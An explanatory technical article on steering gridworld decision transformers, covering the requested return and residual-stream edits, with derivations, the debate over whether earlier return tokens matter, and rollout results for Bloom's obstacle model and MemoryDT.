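# Retargeting gridworld decision transformers by requested return and by residual-stream edits

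## Decision transformers, the gridworld tasks and the two interventions

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions based on how much reward the user wants the agent to collect. It is a method of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which agents act in an environment for numerical rewards. Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but a decision transformer learns from a fixed record of episodes that other agents have already played, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design and tested it on Atari games, simulated walking robots and a key-and-door puzzle.

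Since the amount of reward is an input, a user can change the agent's behaviour by entering a different number. Someone with access to the network's internals can instead keep the number and edit the vectors that the network computes between input and action. Researchers have tried both interventions in gridworlds, small environments made of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. The main studies date from 2023 and cover a few small models, chiefly two that Joseph Bloom trained, which have one and three layers.

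### From recorded episodes to a requested return

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ timesteps. At timestep $t$ the agent receives an observation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and earns a reward $r_t$. Chen and colleagues keep the rewards themselves out of the model's input and put in the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Anyone can compute this number for a recorded episode, because the whole future of that episode is already on file. If the agent earned nothing for six steps and 0.9 on the seventh and last, the return-to-go is 0.9 at all seven. The episode then becomes a repeating sequence:

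$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

The network turns each item into a token, a vector of fixed length, so a history of $K$ timesteps takes $3K$ tokens. It adds a learned vector to all three tokens of a timestep to mark which timestep they belong to.

During training, the network predicts each recorded action $a_t$ from everything up to and including $s_t$. For a finite set of actions, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the recorded action. This loss does not favour high returns. The network learns a conditional distribution, $P(a_t \mid \hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t)$, and the return influences the output only to the extent that it helps predict what the recorded agent did next. It usually helps a lot. In the discussion under his *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis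 of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (May 2023), Bloom describes the return as just another input token, except that it predicts actions unusually well because it comes from a trajectory whose ending is already known.

At run time there are no recorded future rewards to sum, so the user supplies a requested return instead. The network produces an action, and the environment gives a reward. The program subtracts that reward from the requested return, appends the result and the new observation to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next action.

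Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a shortest-path problem. The training data contains only random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. When generation favours the highest return possible at each node, the model pieces together a shortest path, though no expert had demonstrated one. They also compared the model with plain imitation of the best-scoring fraction of the data. On most environments, the model did about as well as imitation with the best choice of fraction. This is consistent with reading the requested return as a filter on the data, so that a request for 0.9 produces the actions of agents that went on to get 0.9. If no recorded agent achieved the requested return, the filter has nothing to select, and training does not determine what the network does.

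### The residual stream and where each intervention enters

The residual stream is a vector that the network keeps for each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the network assigns to the raw input, and each later component adds its output to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j$$

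where $v_j$ is a vector that the head derives from position $j$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector from position $i$ matches a "key" vector from position $j$. The condition $j \le i$ stops a position from drawing on later tokens. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to the vector there.

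After the last layer, the network maps the residual stream at the newest observation to one score per action, called a logit. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Studies of these models therefore mostly report a logit difference, such as left minus right. If that difference is 2, left is about 7.4 times as probable as right.

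Changing the requested return changes the residual stream at the return positions, before the first layer. The model predicts the action at an observation position, so the change can affect the action only after an attention head moves information there from a return position. The experimenter chooses where to make a residual edit, which may add a vector to the stream, or remove or reverse the stream's component along some direction. The edit leaves the requested return unchanged. Neither intervention changes the trained weights, but an edit can put the network into a state that no input would produce, which a new return cannot do.

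### The two tasks

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a Python library of gridworlds that the Farama Foundation maintains. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. It sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares and stands in the middle of the patch's bottom edge.

In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent must cross a room to a green goal square while obstacles move at random. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, the agent earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for reaching the goal, 0 for running out of time, and −1 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the episode. Bloom and Colognese (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, add that walking into a wall also earns −1. All the reward arrives at the end, so the return-to-go stays constant through an episode and works almost as a code for how the episode finished. It is −1 for a crash, 0 for surviving without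 reaching the goal, and at least 0.1 for success, with higher values for faster runs, so no episode can end with a return between −1 and 0.

Memory needs a longer attention span. The agent starts beside an object, either a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and comes to a split with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It succeeds by going to the object that matches the first one. The Farama Foundation's *Memory* page gives the same reward formula for success and 0 for failure, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. Bloom calls the first object the instruction and the other two the targets. Only two things vary, which makes four layouts:

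| Instruction | Key left, ball right | Ball left, key right |
|---|---|---|
| Key | turn left | turn right |
| Ball | turn right | turn left |

Changing the instruction always changes the correct turn, and so does swapping the targets. The correct turn is thus the exclusive or (XOR) of the instruction and the target positions, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, point out that the network therefore cannot solve the task by adding up the contents of the first observation. They also note that on the best route the agent sees the instruction only at the start, so the network has to retrieve it from an earlier position when the agent reaches the split four steps later.

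The highest return an optimal agent can earn in this set-up is 0.892, for reaching the object that the instruction names. If the instruction names a key and an experimenter wants the agent to go to the ball, the experimenter can either request a return of 0 and hope the agent goes to the wrong object, or keep the request at 0.892 and edit the network's internal representation of the instruction. Requesting 0 is less specific, because an agent that wanders until time runs out also earns 0.

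### The two models

| | Obstacle model | MemoryDT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dynamic Obstacles | Memory |
| Layers | 1 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 2 | 8, each 32 wide |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Context | 1 timestep (return and observation) | 9 timesteps (26 tokens) |
| Layer normalisation | none | yes |
| Observation format | 7 × 7 × 3 integers | 7 × 7 × 20 zeros and ones |
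| Possible actions | 3 | 7 |
| Training record | runs stored while another agent was learning | 24,000 episodes from an agent that had finished learning |

Bloom designed the obstacle model to be easy to interpret. He trained versions with zero, one and two layers, several widths and up to nine timesteps of context, and chose the smallest set-up that played robustly. He also left out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it, to keep more of the computation linear. A sample training command on the front page of the code repository, also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, has the same depth, width and number of heads, with 256 hidden units in the MLP and a room of 8 by 8 squares, but it may not be the exact run used in the published analysis. Bloom and Colognese say they tuned the training for interpretability, running it long after the loss had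 stopped falling so that weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, would favour simpler solutions. Clean results on this model are therefore weak evidence about models that were not trained for interpretability.

The model's input format was flawed because it treated category codes as quantities. MiniGrid describes each square by three integers, for object, colour and state, and Bloom fed these in directly. A goal has object number 8 and an obstacle 6, so in a linear layer an obstacle's object number contributes three quarters as much as a goal's. Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as obstacles, until Bloom oversampled the final steps of the recorded episodes. He later told a reader that a better encoding gave mostly similar results.

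The training data came from an agent learning by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method. Bloom kept the episodes the agent generated while it learned, including early ones in which it performed poorly. The data contain many successful episodes with returns around 0.8 and few with low positive returns.

MemoryDT is larger, with over a million parameters. It receives each square as a set of yes-or-no facts, such as "there is a key at this position" or "there is something green at this position", and learns a separate vector for each fact. The observation token is the sum of the vectors for the true facts. Before training, these vectors don't encode which squares are neighbours or that keys on different squares are the same kind of object. The network has to learn any such relation in training. One that it learned is the instruction feature, a direction in the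 space of these vectors that separates a key instruction from a ball instruction.

To generate the training data, Bloom trained a convolutional network with a recurrent memory by PPO until it solved the task reliably, then had it play 24,000 episodes, a third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities. If one action leads another by 5 logits, the agent prefers it by about 148 to 1 at temperature 1 but by only 2.7 to 1 at temperature 5. Sampling at temperature 5 pushed the agent off its usual path, which added failures and some recoveries to the data. It also associated low returns with erratic behaviour, so a request for a return of 0 may make the decision transformer behave like a noisy agent as well as like one heading for the wrong object. The association is loose because the noisy agent sometimes succeeded.

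The published descriptions of MemoryDT disagree in two places. Comments under the October 2023 post give the context as nine timesteps in one reply and ten in another. Nine fits a context of 26 tokens, which holds nine returns, nine observations and the eight actions between them. The conversion rule in the code's documentation, *src.decision_transformer package*, also converts 26 tokens to nine timesteps. The May 2023 post gives the length of the return embedding as 128. That cannot be right, because the network adds the embedding to a stream 256 wide. The figure is probably left over from the obstacle model.

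Padding affects every experiment with the requested return. When an episode has lasted fewer than nine steps, the program fills the empty observation slots with zeros and the empty return slots with the user's initial request. Reward arrives only when the episode ends, so the requested return stays constant until then. Changing the request in MemoryDT therefore changes nine identical tokens at once, compared with one in the obstacle model.

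### What counts as retargeting

Retargeting means making a trained agent competently pursue a different outcome without retraining its original weights. The term comes from John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search", which means finding where an AI system represents its aim and replacing it with another. Bloom and Colognese cite that proposal as a motive for studying decision transformers, though they chose a task too simple to need anything like search. The definition used here concerns behaviour and does not require the network to search.

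In a MemoryDT episode where the instruction is a key and the key lies to the left, an intervention that makes the network prefer right at the split has changed the agent's action. If the agent then walks on and reaches the ball, the outcome has changed too. If it turns right, turns back, tries to pick up a wall and runs out of time, the intervention has only damaged its competence. Both episodes score 0, so an experimenter has to record where the agent ended up as well as the reward. The experimenter also has to test several layouts to distinguish a new target from a habit of turning right. An intervention that makes the agent turn right everywhere sends it to the wrong object in two of the four layouts and to the correct one in the other two.

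Many experiments stop at the first action and report how far the logits moved. The usual measure is the restored logit difference. Let *base* be the logit difference in the unaltered run, *target* the difference in a run that really has the desired property (for instance, one where the experimenter swapped the key for a ball in the environment), and *edited* the difference after the intervention. Then

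$$\text{restored logit difference} = \frac{\text{edited} - \text{base}}{\text{target} - \text{base}}$$

If left minus right is 3 in the base run, −5 in the target run and −3 after an edit, the result is (−3 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.75, so the edit closed three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means no effect, 1 means a full match with the target run, below 0 means a move in the wrong direction, and above 1 means an overshoot. Bloom's May 2023 post and Bloom and Bailey both use this formula, but they use the labels "clean" and "corrupt" in opposite ways, so "base" and "target" are safer names.

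The fraction does not show whether the preferred action changed. In the example, the network switches from preferring left to preferring right once the fraction exceeds 0.375. But with a base of 3 and a target of 1, an edit could score a perfect 1 and the network would still prefer left.

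## Derivation: what changing the return does inside the network

### A new return moves the stream along one direction

Bloom's two models turn the requested return into a vector with a linear layer. A return $R_i$ at timestep $i$ therefore gives its position in the residual stream the starting value

$$x_i = R_i w + b + \tau_i$$

where $w$ is a learned vector, $b$ is a constant vector (possibly zero) and $\tau_i$ is the vector that marks the timestep. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes the return in MemoryDT in the same way, as a number that magnifies one vector before the network adds it to the stream.

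If the user replaces a request of $R$ with $R'$, the constant and the timestep vector cancel, which leaves

$$x_i' - x_i = (R' - R)\,w$$

The shift is the same at every return position because the program subtracts the same past rewards from either requested return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) defines this operation for decision transformers in general as adding one constant to every return in the context window.

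Adding $(R' - R)w$ to the residual stream at the return positions before the first layer gives exactly the same logits as changing the request from $R$ to $R'$. Changing the return is therefore a residual edit along one direction, at one layer and one kind of position. In MemoryDT, lowering the request from 0.892 to 0 subtracts $0.892w$ at nine positions. In the obstacle model, lowering it from 0.9 to −1 subtracts $1.9w$ at a single position.

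Bloom and Colognese found that, in the obstacle model, the dot product of $w$ with the "forward minus right" direction is about 1.13, and with "right minus left" about −0.16. Lowering the requested return by 1.9 therefore lowers the forward-minus-right component at the return position by about 2.1. The attention head that carries this change to the observation position also multiplies it by learned matrices, so the final change in the logits can be quite different.

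The formula is exact only if the embedding is linear. Chen and colleagues followed their linear layer with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When $R$ is large, $Rw$ dominates the sum and the division cancels its length, so the token approaches a fixed vector and raising the requested return further hardly changes it. The obstacle model has neither this step nor the tanh nonlinearity that the original code applied to the embeddings, so the formula holds there. In MemoryDT, the return still shifts the initial residual stream by a multiple of $w$, but later components receive a copy rescaled by layer normalisation, so doubling the shift does not double its effect.

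Changing the requested return moves MemoryDT's input, which has 26 tokens of 256 numbers each (6,656 in total), only along a single line. An unconstrained residual edit can move the residual stream in any direction after any layer, and can act directly at the observation position that produces the action.

The restrictions on a new return also help keep the network's input close to what it saw in training. The network was trained on many different returns, so if $R'$ is common in the training data, the shifted stream is similar to ones it has learned to handle. Training provides no such assurance for an arbitrary vector of arbitrary length. Adding the same constant to every return in the window also preserves the differences between neighbouring returns, which equal the rewards the agent earned between them. If an experimenter changed only the latest return in MemoryDT from 0.892 to 0, the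 input would imply that the agent had just earned 0.892 and the episode had then continued, which never happens in the Memory task. Bloom changed the return at all positions in his patching experiment for this reason.

The protection covers only returns that occur in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes requesting a return far above those recorded as asking the model to extrapolate. The same problem can arise when the requested return is within the recorded range but missing from the data, as with −0.5 in Dynamic Obstacles.

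### The return reweights what recorded agents did

Bayes' rule gives the response that a perfectly trained network would make to this shift. Let $h$ be the history up to the current observation, $a$ an action and $R$ the return-to-go. The probability that a recorded agent took $a$ and went on to earn $R$ can be factored in two ways:

$$P(a \mid h)\,P(R \mid h, a) = P(R \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, R)$$

Dividing by $P(R \mid h)$, which is the same for every action, gives

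$$P(a \mid h, R) \propto P(a \mid h)\,P(R \mid h, a)$$

The first factor is how often recorded agents took the action in this situation, whatever happened afterwards. The second is how often the action led to the requested return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive this result in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) and describe the trained policy as a reweighted copy of the recorded behaviour.

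Take a hypothetical junction where recorded agents made the correct turn 60% of the time. A high return followed the correct turn with probability 0.9 and the wrong turn with probability 0.1, and all other episodes returned 0. Under a high request, the probability of the correct turn is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.93$$

and under a request for 0 it is

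$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14$$

The same calculation is simpler in logits. The logit difference between the two turns is the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. The prior contributes $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ under both requests. The likelihood ratio contributes $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ under the high request and −2.20 under the zero request, so the logit difference goes from 2.60 to −1.79.

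The request's effect therefore depends on how well the turn predicted the return in the data. If a high return had followed the correct turn with probability 0.6 and the wrong turn with probability 0.4, the high request would give the correct turn a probability of 0.69, and the zero request would give it 0.5, so requesting failure would not favor the wrong turn.

The prior also matters. With the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, if recorded agents had made the wrong turn only once in a thousand times, a request for 0 would still give the correct turn a probability of about 0.99, because most of the recorded failures would have followed a correct turn. If no agent had ever made the wrong turn, no request could produce it. This is one reason the noisy episodes in MemoryDT's training data matter, since without them there would be few failures for a request for 0 to select.

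The probability $P(R \mid h, a)$ reflects everything that happened after the action, including the recorded agent's later choices. Suppose some agents turned the wrong way in the Memory task, turned back and still earned a high return. A network that makes the wrong turn under a high request should then favour turning back, because the request is still in its input. In a deterministic environment, the ideal network never takes an action that makes the requested return impossible. It therefore achieves exactly that return, provided some recorded agent did so from the same start.

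Chance events weaken this result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\epsilon$, that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of recorded episodes achieve the requested return from each starting state, and that the request falls by each reward received. The average return then falls short of the request by at most

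$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

They also give small examples in which the shortfall is large. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, another returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the recorded agents chose each equally often. An agent asked for a return of 1 always picks the gamble, since only the gamble has ever returned 1, and its average return is 0.1. Requesting 0.9 fixes this, but changing the request does not always help. Suppose instead that a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1, both otherwise return 0, and the recorded agents chose the good one only 10% of the time. The prior and the likelihood then cancel exactly, so a request for 1 gives each action a probability of one half. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it would make the agent choose the good action less often.

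The Memory task has almost no randomness of this kind once an episode starts, so it fits the theory better than Dynamic Obstacles does. Real networks also learn from limited data. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) show in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for nearly deterministic environments and a well-behaved model, the gap between requested and achieved returns consists mainly of a small bias and a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Rollouts are needed to test whether trained gridworld models achieve returns close to those requested.

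### Outcomes that earn the same return

A requested return cannot distinguish between two outcomes that earn the same return. Suppose that from some point in the Memory task, 30% of recorded episodes ended at the wrong object and 20% ran out of time, both earning 0. Given a request for 0, the ideal network reaches the wrong object in 60% of episodes and runs out of time in 40%, the same ratio as in the data. Requesting any other return cannot change this ratio, because it would be a request for success.

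In Dynamic Obstacles, Bloom and Colognese found that their model avoided walls even when the requested return was −1, which it could have earned by hitting either a wall or an obstacle. The request specified only the return, so the model's avoidance of walls came from something else it had learned. A residual-stream edit could in principle control which kind of collision occurs, if the network represents the two kinds along different directions.

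### Three ways to reverse a turn

In the Memory task the ideal turn depends on three facts, and each has two values. Let $I$ be +1 if the instruction is a key and −1 if it is a ball. Let $L$ be +1 if the key is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let $G$ be +1 for a high requested return and −1 for a request of 0, taken here to mean going to the wrong object. If +1 stands for left and −1 for right, the ideal turn is

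$$T = I \times L \times G$$

| Change to the starting case | $I$ | $L$ | $G$ | Ideal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | left |
| Swap the instruction | −1 | +1 | +1 | right |
| Swap the targets | +1 | −1 | +1 | right |
| Request 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | right |
| Swap the instruction and request 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | left |

Reversing any one factor reverses the turn, and reversing two restores it. If an edit makes the agent turn right instead of left, it may have reversed the network's representation of the instruction, of the targets or of the return. Recording which object the agent reaches doesn't distinguish these cases. The real key is still on the left, so an agent that turns right and keeps going reaches the ball in all three. Combining the edit with a real swap doesn't distinguish them either, because the product is the same whichever factor the edit reversed.

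Bloom reports that requesting a return of 0 makes MemoryDT's preferences much more diffuse and gives some probability to useless actions such as "drop" and "done", which never happens at 0.90. If an edit reverses the turn but leaves the preferences sharp, it is therefore less likely to have worked through the return. Separating the instruction from the targets requires a measurement inside the network, or a different decision that depends on only one of them.

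The formula describes ideal behaviour, and MemoryDT follows it imperfectly. Bloom and Bailey found that reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the preferred turn for one arrangement of the targets when the requested return was 0.892.

The product also limits what the shift $(R' - R)w$ can do by itself. The network adds the same vector whatever the instruction and the targets are. If everything after the embedding were linear, a new return would change the left-minus-right logit difference by the same amount in all four layouts, so a request for 0 would push the agent in the same direction in all of them. The ideal response is a push to the right in two layouts and to the left in the other two, so the network needs its nonlinear parts, the attention weights and the MLP layers, to combine the return with the rest of the input.

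### Whether the older returns matter

MemoryDT receives nine copies of the same return, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that a decision transformer needs only the latest one. Since $R_i - R_{i+1} = r_i$, a list of returns contains the same information as the latest return plus the rewards already earned. Only the latest return concerns the future, so the older ones can help only if knowing past rewards helps.

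Wang and colleagues say they do not, based on the standard theory of partially observable environments, in which the agent cannot see the full state. The agent's knowledge takes the form of a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the hidden state is $s$. After action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the standard update is

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ the probability of observing $o$ there. Rewards do not appear in the formula, and the belief contains everything the agent needs to act well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latest return, the observations and the actions are enough.

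The argument assumes that past rewards give no information about the hidden state beyond what the observations give. Izadi and Precup (2005) had already disputed this in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They added rewards to the belief update and reported faster and better solutions on several standard problems.

Dark Room, a gridworld in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), is a clear counterexample. The agent sees only its own coordinates and must infer the goal's location from rewards. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in the north-east or south-west corner, and the agent has just stepped into the north-east corner. Its coordinates are the same in either case, so the standard update leaves the odds at 50:50, but the reward shows which corner has the goal. Now suppose the latest return is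 1. The agent may have found the goal, with one more reward to collect there, or it may have found nothing, with its first reward still to collect in the other corner. The previous return distinguishes the two cases, because it was 2 if the agent was rewarded for that step and 1 if it was not. A model that receives only the latest return doesn't have enough information to choose between staying and leaving.

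Researchers still use this kind of task. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) tested a decision-transformer variant in Dark Room on grids of up to 40 by 20 squares, and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) used a 10 by 10 version with 80 goals for training and 20 for testing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the full list of returns can help when beliefs depend on rewards, or when two states look almost alike but yield very different rewards. In such cases they would rather add the reward to the observation than give it its own token.

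A further condition is that the recorded agents' actions do not depend on past rewards once the past states and actions are known. A decision transformer predicts those actions, and if an agent changed its route after a disappointing reward, the model could predict the change more easily with that reward as input. Wachi and colleagues explicitly assume that this condition holds.

Both conditions hold during an episode of the Memory task, because every reward so far has been 0 in all four layouts. The older returns are redundant there, but the trained network may still use them. Bloom found that when the requested return was 0, later tokens in one attention head attended to an older return token. Editing only the latest return position in MemoryDT could therefore leave the copy the network uses unchanged.

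### A return that scales and shifts a hidden state

Wang and colleagues built their argument into a new design, the Decoupled Decision Transformer. Its transformer processes only observations and actions, which cuts the input from $3K$ tokens to $2K$. The latest return enters after the last layer, where it changes the hidden state that produces the action. Let $\hat{h}$ be that state after normalisation. The network computes

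$$h' = \gamma(R) \odot \hat{h} + \beta(R)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A single linear layer turns the return into the scale $\gamma(R)$ and the shift $\beta(R)$. If $g$ and $v$ are the learned rates at which they change with the return, a change from $R$ to $R'$ alters the hidden state by

$$(R' - R)(g \odot \hat{h} + v)$$

In the ordinary design the corresponding change is $(R' - R)w$, which is the same for every history. In the decoupled design it depends on $\hat{h}$, so the return can reverse the effect of something the network has already computed. If one entry of $\hat{h}$ held the product of instruction and target layout, a scale that was positive for high returns and negative for a return of 0 would complete the three-way product in one step. This is only a possibility, because Wang and colleagues did not train the design on the Memory task. Unlike in MemoryDT,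 the return also cannot affect which past observations the decoupled model attends to.

The main tests used D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, where an expert scores about 100. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary decision transformer with their own design and with a masked version of the ordinary one that blocks attention to every return except the latest.

| Robot and dataset | Ordinary | Masked | Decoupled |
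|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |

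The decoupled design scores higher than the ordinary one on all nine datasets, by 7.7 points on average, though almost half of the total gain comes from one dataset (Hopper, medium). The Value-Guided Decision Transformer, which adds a learned estimate of future reward, scores higher than the decoupled design on seven of the nine.

Masking gains only 0.4 points on average, which supports the claim that the older returns are unnecessary on these tasks but also suggests that they did little harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the decoupled model's improvement partly to better use of attention, and show that this model concentrates more on recent timesteps. But the masked model cannot attend to old returns either, and it barely improves. Most of the decoupled model's gain seems to come from how the latest return enters the computation, or from removing it from the token sequence. Adding a second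 layer with a nonlinearity to the module lowered the Hopper medium score from 99.4 to 90.3.

The test most similar to the gridworlds was the puzzle game 2048, where the agent has a few discrete actions and earns a single reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The return stays constant until then, as it does in the Memory task. All three models scored 0.93. These benchmarks also measure only how much reward a model collects, so they don't show whether the decoupled design would match a low requested return more closely than an ordinary decision transformer.

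## Rollouts: does behaviour follow the requested return?

A rollout is an episode in which the trained model chooses every action. To test whether the requested return controls behaviour, an experimenter runs many rollouts at each of several requested returns and plots a calibration curve of average achieved return against requested return. If the model always achieved the requested return, the curve would be a diagonal line.

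### The obstacle model at three requests

The obstacle model's curve is S-shaped. Bloom reports in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* that it meets the diagonal at requests of −1, 0 and about 1, and bends away in between. He describes the model's behaviour at −1, 0 and 0.90, using 0.90 instead of 1 because the reward shrinks with every step, so no agent can earn exactly 1.

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
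|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | avoids | does not avoid | avoids |
| 0 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 0.90 | avoids | avoids | enters |

The agent therefore usually crashes when asked for a return of −1, runs out of time when asked for 0, and reaches the goal when asked for 0.90. The result at 0 is the most informative because the agent has to avoid both the obstacles and the goal for the whole episode, which an agent that was merely bad at the task would not do. A reader asked whether the model at −1 might just be the high-return model with a bias towards turning left. Bloom answered that the behaviour is characteristically different, and the table supports him, since an agent that turned more often would walk into fewer obstacles.

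The boundaries between behaviours are less clear than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the post, Bloom writes that the model avoids obstacles once the requested return exceeds 0.2 or 0.3, although the table shows it avoiding them at 0. He also mentions that the model's actual returns vary somewhat when the requested return is 0.

The training data explain much of the S shape. No episode can return a value between −1 and 0, so Bloom argues that nobody should judge the model on requests in that range. Returns between 0 and 1 measure how quickly the agent reaches the goal. Under the reward formula, an agent earns 0.8 if it reaches the goal after 22% of the time limit, and 0.3 if it takes 78%. Bloom says that when asked for about 0.3, the model earns close to 0.8, a far more common return in the data, which means it reaches the goal much earlier than requested.

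### Do random obstacles excuse the curve?

Bloom's post also cites the obstacles as a cause. To earn exactly 0.3, the agent must arrive on one particular step, and a randomly moving obstacle can delay it.

A commenter replied that randomness alone should not bend the curve. Obstacles might make it hard to arrive after exactly 14 steps, but an agent could still arrive after 10 to 18, and the early and late arrivals would average out. Bloom agreed that this was probably right for a model with unlimited data, but suggested that this model had been trained on too few slow successes. He also said that arriving at the wrong time probably adds very little to the training loss compared with failing when the requested return requires success, so the model may use little of its capacity for timing.

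The commenter's objection seems correct, and the task's structure strengthens it. The agent chooses whether to step onto the goal, and the model receives the current timestep as input. No recorded episode that reached the goal at 22% of the time limit has a return of 0.3. A perfectly trained model given a requested return of 0.3 would therefore never step onto the goal that early, however the obstacles moved. The obstacle model does so because it learned the task imperfectly. Training it on more episodes that reach the goal late would show whether a shortage of them is the cause.

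### MemoryDT goes to the other object

MemoryDT's one important action is the turn at the end of the corridor. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes an interactive app that Bloom used to explore the model's behaviour. The user moves the agent while the app displays the model's probability for each action. The user can choose the most probable actions or move the agent off its usual route.

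When the requested return is 0.90, the agent walks to the end of the corridor, then turns and walks to the object that matches the instruction. When the requested return is 0, it turns the other way and walks to the opposite object. This meets the definition of retargeting, but the evidence is descriptive, because Bloom illustrates each request with one trajectory and reports the rest from his own play.

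He also says the calibration resembles the obstacle model's. MemoryDT distinguishes success from failure, but it has not learned how the return depends on the time taken.

When the requested return is 0, the model's action preferences are diffuse, especially if the user has moved the agent off its usual route. The useless actions that then appear, such as "drop" and "done", come from the training data. The agent that Bloom recorded had received a bonus for unpredictable behaviour during its own training, and had learned to earn it with useless actions that barely reduced its reward. Sampling at high temperature then added more of these actions to the data.

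A reader reported a simpler case of the same effect in a similar model he had trained on Frozen Lake, a small gridworld, using a mixture of a trained agent's actions and random ones. With a requested return of 1, the model produced the trained agent's actions, and with a requested return of 0, it gave every action the same probability. Nothing in that data associated a return of 0 with a particular destination, so requesting 0 only produced random behaviour. In MemoryDT's data, however, some failures ended at the wrong object, and on the usual route the most probable action under a request of 0 still leads to that object. A program that always takes the most probable action should therefore reach the wrong object more reliably than one that samples from the model's probabilities.

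The choice of object also depends heavily on a single step, the turn. Bloom found that once the agent has turned, the model goes forward even if it preferred the other direction one step earlier. If a user requests 0.90 but forces the wrong turn, the agent will usually walk on to the wrong object, though turning back would still earn a reward. A perfectly trained model would turn back if enough recorded agents had done so. The requested return therefore controls MemoryDT's turn much better than its behaviour after a mistake.

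The one exception, which Bloom calls the "look back", occurs when the request is about 0.9, the instruction is a key, and the key is on the left with the ball on the right. At the split, no action is clearly the most probable. If the user always takes the most probable action, the agent turns right twice, which leaves it facing back down the corridor with the instruction in view. It then turns right a third time and goes to the key. Three right turns have the same effect as one left turn, so the agent still succeeds but takes two extra steps.

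In the same layout, a request of 0 gives an 88% probability of turning right, towards the ball. Bloom takes this as a sign that the model has the information to distinguish the losing turn from the winning one, despite its indecision at 0.9. Alternatively, the recorded agent may sometimes have looked back, which would make a right turn compatible with a high return. A right turn is the most probable first action for both requests, so recording only that action would show no difference between them, even though the agent ends at the key in one case and at the ball in the other.

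### A near reward or a distant treasure

In the Memory task, wandering and going to the wrong object both earn 0, so the return doesn't distinguish them. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids this ambiguity by giving its two outcomes different positive rewards. In a corridor, the agent can claim a nearby reward of 0.4. To earn 1.0, it must first move away from that reward, then fetch a key, go through a door and claim a treasure.

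The model has 18,371 parameters and learned from 4,000 recorded trajectories of mixed quality. The evaluation used three starting positions and 300 episodes for each request. In every episode, the model took the nearby reward when the requested return was 0.4 and reached the treasure when it was 1.0.

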